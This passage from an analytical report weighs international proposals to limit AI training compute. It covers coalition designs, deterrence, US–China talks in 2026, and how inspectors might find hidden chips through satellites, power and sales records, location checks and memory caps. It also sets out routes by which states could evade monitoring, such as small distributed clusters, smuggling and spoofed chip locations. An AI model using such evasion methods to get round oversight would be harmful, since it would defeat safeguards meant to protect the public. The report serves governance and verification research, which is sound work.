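| Sabotage | Any threatened great power | The project itself | Missile strikes | Rivals can find a project in time and limit the conflict |

### How the approaches would affect three countries

Suppose a small country with 2,000 H100s refuses to join any agreement. Cutting off its supply of chips would stop it from competing with the leading developers, but its existing chips, running at half speed, could still reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft in about 12 days. Keeping it within the rules would require it to accept supervision. MIRI recognises that monitoring costs weigh most on small economies, so it wants the United States and China to pay for most of the early work. Free open-weight models may make the draft's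 main inducement to join, access to supervised computing, less attractive.

The other approaches would affect this small country less, or more crudely. Middle powers could recruit it by promising to share any retaliation. Belfield's agreement would matter mainly if the country wanted to become a compute haven, and would then work well because the country would need many new chips. A great power could sabotage its data centre, but that would be plain coercion, since the small country could not threaten anything in return.

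A rich country with 100,000 H100-equivalents is a much harder case. At half speed it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four months, and its chips would take years to wear out. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with large chip stocks join. It expects them to join because most depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. That is plausible if both superpowers are in the coalition. If one stays out, the rich country could turn to that superpower for chips and markets, and the middle powers' trade penalties would be much less effective.

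Rich countries can also bargain for exceptions. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports, and American rules already give the Emirates better terms than most countries whose chip imports need a licence. A rich country that joined the MIRI coalition and later decided to leave would also be dangerous. During its 12 months' notice, 100,000 chips running at half speed could do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, three times as many as the Grok 4 run took. The draft agreement relies on inspectors getting control of the chips well before the notice expires.

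No approach deals well with a nuclear-armed great power that refuses. If Russia stayed outside a coalition of the United States, China and their allies, its main constraint would be a lack of chips, which it could not easily make itself. Bombing a Russian data centre would risk nuclear war. If the United States or China refused, the MIRI coalition could not begin.

The middle powers designed their agreement for that situation, but they produce a fifth of the world's output and would be trying to isolate some of their largest trading partners. Taiwan and South Korea could apply the most pressure through chips, although both depend on the United States for their security. Belfield's agreement would offer China a way to buy the most advanced foreign chips, while current controls allow it nothing better than Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence. But China could refuse the offer because it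 also makes its own chips, probably about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

Sabotage is aimed at this kind of rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if Chinese planners thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. They might try limited strikes or cyberattacks on American data centres, chip factories and laboratories. The approach depends on whether the conflict would then stay limited.

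### Could pressure cause a war?

The MIRI draft tries to reduce the risk of war by limiting Protective Actions and making members promise not to treat them as aggression, but a country that never signed has made no such promise. The draft's precedents for using force are also only partly reassuring, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. North Korea did develop nuclear weapons, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give them up.

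Scher and colleagues reply that a clear threat is more likely to deter and that the written conditions help prevent abuse. The Executive Council would review each action, though its founding members are the two countries most likely to carry one out. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would make war between great powers more likely. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a race, but it does not settle whether the coalition needs a military clause. A coalition that relied only on chip controls and sanctions would carry less risk of war, but it would give up its strongest response to a country that ignored both.

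### Who would pay at the start?

Early members would face most of the costs, because they would have to watch many outsiders with few partners to help. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would largely solve this problem by founding the coalition and paying for its early work.

The middle powers' 20% condition means that signing places little burden on a country until enough others have signed, but it does not remove the temptation to stay outside while others form the group. Once the agreement took effect, a group with only a fifth of the world's economy would have to withstand retaliation. In Hagen and Schneider's model of climate agreements, sanctions made membership less attractive when the coalition was small. The middle powers' proposal would spread the retaliation over all members, which would reduce the harm to each one but would not make the group stronger.

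### What if the prize looks decisive?

A government may accept severe penalties if it thinks superintelligence would give it lasting power over its rivals. Suppose it values winning at ten years of national output and sees a one-in-ten chance of success. Leaving aside the danger of losing control of the AI, it should be willing to accept penalties worth up to one year's output. If its chance rises to one in two, that limit rises to five years' output. The same sanctions therefore become less effective as the government's chance of success grows.

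The middle-power proposal acknowledges that diplomatic and economic pressure might work if countries applied it early, but that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to winning. The MIRI coalition would depend less on an outsider's decisions because it would withhold chips as well as applying pressure. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enough powerful people will believe in the rewards of a dangerous project that deterrence alone cannot work, so the coalition has to make such projects impossible. If China, the United States and their allies all joined, no outsider could soon build a modern chip industry. But existing chip stocks, smuggling and better training methods would still limit how long the coalition could prevent a dangerous project.

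### What if others do not believe in the danger?

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint but fears that the other will cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Simple scores show why this matters. A government that takes the danger seriously might value the possible outcomes like this:

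- 3 if both countries hold back
- 2 if it races alone
- 1 if both race
- 0 if it holds back and the other races

Suppose holding back is worth 3 to a country if the other also holds back and 0 if the other races, while racing is worth 2 if the other holds back and 1 if both race. If the other country holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one half, so inspections can produce a stable agreement if they convince each country that the other is more likely than not to hold back.

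A government that doubts the danger would swap the two highest scores, valuing racing alone at 3. Holding back is then worth 2q and racing 1 + 2q, so racing is better however good the inspections are. Trade penalties or a lack of chips could still change its decision, and evidence of the danger would change its scores.

MIRI expects the threat to become clearer. It compares its coalition to alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The examples show that enemies can cooperate against a greater enemy, but MIRI chose them because the alliances did form. Their members also faced armies that were already attacking or plainly about to. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that superintelligence is not as clear or external a threat. It imagines a world where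 either the United States or China is fairly confident of the danger and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The coalition could begin there only if that hesitation led the second country to accept inspections.

### What governments have agreed

No governments have agreed to limit compute or capability jointly, or to penalise countries that stay outside such a limit. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

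The talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, while Washington at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

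When President Xi visited Washington in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The agreement does not concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts still saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

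Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

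The US-China agreement on human control of military decisions goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered AI control of nuclear weapons. But it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

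Scher and colleagues outline six stages towards a safe transition to superintelligence, and their full agreement would take effect at the fourth. The understanding on military decisions resembles the joint declaration in the first stage, and the channel for reporting incidents belongs to the second. The United States and China have not agreed to the second stage's other main measures, which include yearly confidential disclosures about their most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would begin only in the third stage.

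Trump has shown little interest in going that far. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. VOA reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and called it "almost completely good". He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

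## How much unmonitored computing can stay hidden?

Any agreement that limits compute depends on finding chips whose owners would rather not declare them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compared eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. They sorted the measures into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and finding the chips that are already outside. The proposals contain more measures for controlling monitored chips than for either of the other tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

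### Where each task breaks down

A method's enforcement breaking point is the size of training run or site below which the method stops working. It matters because better training techniques keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Once inspectors control a site, its size makes little difference to how easily they can monitor it. They can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matches the records. If they still have doubts, they can have the machines switched off and check that they stay off. A lower cap costs more to enforce because there are more sites to watch, but each chip is as easy to monitor as before.

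New chips are also fairly easy to follow because few factories make them. Inspectors could record every chip from fabrication to installation and halt any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced chips in the next few years. As caps fall and simpler chips become sufficient, such a factory would become more feasible, but it would still be larger and easier to spot than the computing sites it supplied.

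That judgement leaves out politics, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The search for hidden chips is the weakest point only if the agreement includes every country with advanced chip factories. If China stayed outside, its factories would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year that no inspector could track, and tracking new chips would fail at once, whatever the size of the cap.

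In such an agreement, inspectors would need to search for old chips only once, at the start, because new ones could no longer go unmonitored. But that search gets harder as the cap falls, because smaller sites leave fewer traces and could be in many more buildings.

### What satellites can see

A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and must release nearly all of it as heat. It needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

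The table compares these sizes with three proposed caps, assuming the chips run at half their rated speed. MIRI's draft agreement has the lowest cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
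|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |

Ten thousand H100e would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year at that speed. Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap well above that level, because any site able to break it within a year would usually be visible. They help little with MIRI's cap, which about 63 chips could break in a year.

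The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below. The largest of the four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well under 10. Intelligence agencies may also see more than public researchers can. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in Clymer's test. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

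### What the records show

Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold about 15% of the chips. The chips it has not located are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and inspectors could ask the known owners where their other chips are.

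The remaining 4.5 million chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of them to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China.

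The largest hidden cluster could have at most a million chips. If one government pooled all of them, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 12 days with the chips running at half speed. The chips are much more likely to belong to many unconnected buyers. Even so, 1% of them in one place could exceed MIRI's cap in about two days.

### What each method needs from the country

Of these methods, only satellites work without the country's cooperation. Aircraft can photograph a building in much finer detail and from the side, but the country can close its airspace to them, and like satellites they show only the outside.

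Monitors need the local power company's cooperation to get electricity records. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study reports how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

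Sales records are more useful against a country that refuses to cooperate, because the sellers hold them. They become less useful when a buyer resells the chips, and inspectors then need help from the reseller's country. Even a willing government may know little. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, admitted that the government did not know who was importing the chips.

An informant can reveal a site that no other method would detect. MIRI's draft offers legal protection to people who report forbidden work, but this protects people less if they live in a country outside the agreement. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them.

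Inspections give the best evidence but need the most consent. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both countries had signed those treaties, and an agreement cannot require a country that has not joined to admit inspectors. Even a member may refuse to open a military data centre.

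A government can learn something about an uncooperative country's hardware but very little about how the country uses it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and spying can show another state's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in power and computing, but that its computations stay mostly hidden. They think countries could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious work, but only if both sides took part.

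*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Such searches are unreliable, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a search for large buildings could miss the run. Tracking chips also works better against a non-party, because it relies on the countries that make and sell the chips.

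### Controls built into the chip

A location check could show roughly where a chip is. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which contains a coded proof of the chip's identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic can cause delays. The check also depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could give a false location.

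Basic location tracking for chips is in use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can show what country a chip is in, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These chips are probably no more than one or two per cent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is now making the software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies and will check sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

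The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would go further. The chip industry has publicly doubted that the bill's requirements are feasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged timed signals to be the cheapest way to comply, according to the same report.

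The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site in place of electronic checks, and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes this version in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that owners can easily defeat inspections they can foresee, and wants random visits or very short notice, both of which nuclear inspectors already use.

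Location checks on chips are least useful where hidden capacity is most likely. Huawei has no reason to build an American check into its chips, so China would have to agree to an equivalent. China is already suspicious, and its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible secret access to Nvidia's products, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia also designed its location software first for the Blackwell generation, which has stronger security features, and in December 2025 it was still studying what it could do for older chips such as the H100.

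Researchers have shown that an H100 can respond to a location check, but only if its owner allows it. Inspectors know something is wrong when a registered chip stops responding. The check doesn't help them find chips that smugglers moved before anyone registered them, because nobody expects those chips to respond.

Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show what work it does, and the mechanisms that would show this are much less advanced. Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware control and finds that those an international treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. One of them is a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work started now, meters would be common between 2032 and 2034.

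Scher and Thiergart mention a quicker option, a secure processor that technicians could add to existing chips after less than two years of development. The technicians would need physical access to each machine, so the owner would have to cooperate.

### Limiting memory as well as speed

MIRI's draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100e without monitoring. Developers could try to get around this limit by training one model across many small clusters linked over the internet. The draft forbids that, but inspectors who found only one of these clusters would see nothing unlawful.

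Training a large model requires a lot of memory close to the processors, and some chips have much more of it for their speed than others. A limit set only at the processing speed of 16 H100s would allow unmonitored clusters with far more memory than those chips have. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit on memory. A cluster would need monitoring if it had either more processing speed than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

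MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and require five times as many sites. Those tens of thousands of sites would all need technicians, any of whom might report the operation. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the conclusion that the limit would require many more sites is more reliable than the exact multiples.

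Cost alone would probably not stop a government. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines training on clusters too small to trigger monitoring. According to MIRI, the study found that less than $4 billion of hardware would be enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Megaspeed, a single Singapore firm, imported Nvidia hardware worth more than that. Rahman therefore recommends combining limits on clusters with chip tracking, checks on financial records and protection for informants.

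The memory limit also has little effect on a country that has not joined, which can ignore it and train in one large data centre. It mainly guards against cheating by parties and by companies in their territory. It does not stop anyone from running a finished model either, because 1,280 gigabytes is enough for the largest open-weight models.

### Is the window closing?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that would weaken that ability. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, new kinds of AI, the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can run without human help. He considers six difficult to reverse, including losing track of chips, and four reversible.

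A state's refusal to admit inspectors is one of the four reversible developments, but it can still do permanent damage. The state may meanwhile train a dangerous model that it cannot later prove it has deleted. Barnett thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early with measures he considers cheap, such as recording where chips are, keeping chipmaking concentrated and steering small buyers towards large cloud companies.

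The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they are most convincing for knowledge and files, which nobody can recall once they spread. Permanently losing technical control does not always lead to the feared result, though. Centrifuge technology spread permanently, and most of the countries that could have used it to build a bomb chose not to. Some of the measures also have bigger drawbacks than Barnett implies. A country that wants to run its own AI would lose independence if it had to rent computing from a few foreign companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking tools would give China more reason to develop its own.

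Governments can only partly foresee the point of no return, when a dangerous model could be trained at a site too small to detect reliably. Repeating the Grok 4 training run within a year would take about 32,000 H100-equivalent chips running at half speed, and satellites could find a site that large. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 10,000 chips will be enough in just over a year, and a site of that size is close to the limit of what satellites reliably detect. Governments can work out when training for an existing ability will become this hard to detect, but they cannot do so for a future ability, and they do not know which one will be dangerous.

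The case for acting early is stronger for chips than for anything else on the list, because chip production is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make more compute in 2026, about 23 million H100e, than the whole world had at the end of 2025. A tracking system that started late would therefore still cover most of the world's compute within a few years, which might satisfy a government that only wants to stay ahead. But a cap depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system. If one chip in twenty goes missing, the rate implied by the unaccounted million, each year of delay at the 2026 rate of production adds more than a million chips for inspectors to find.
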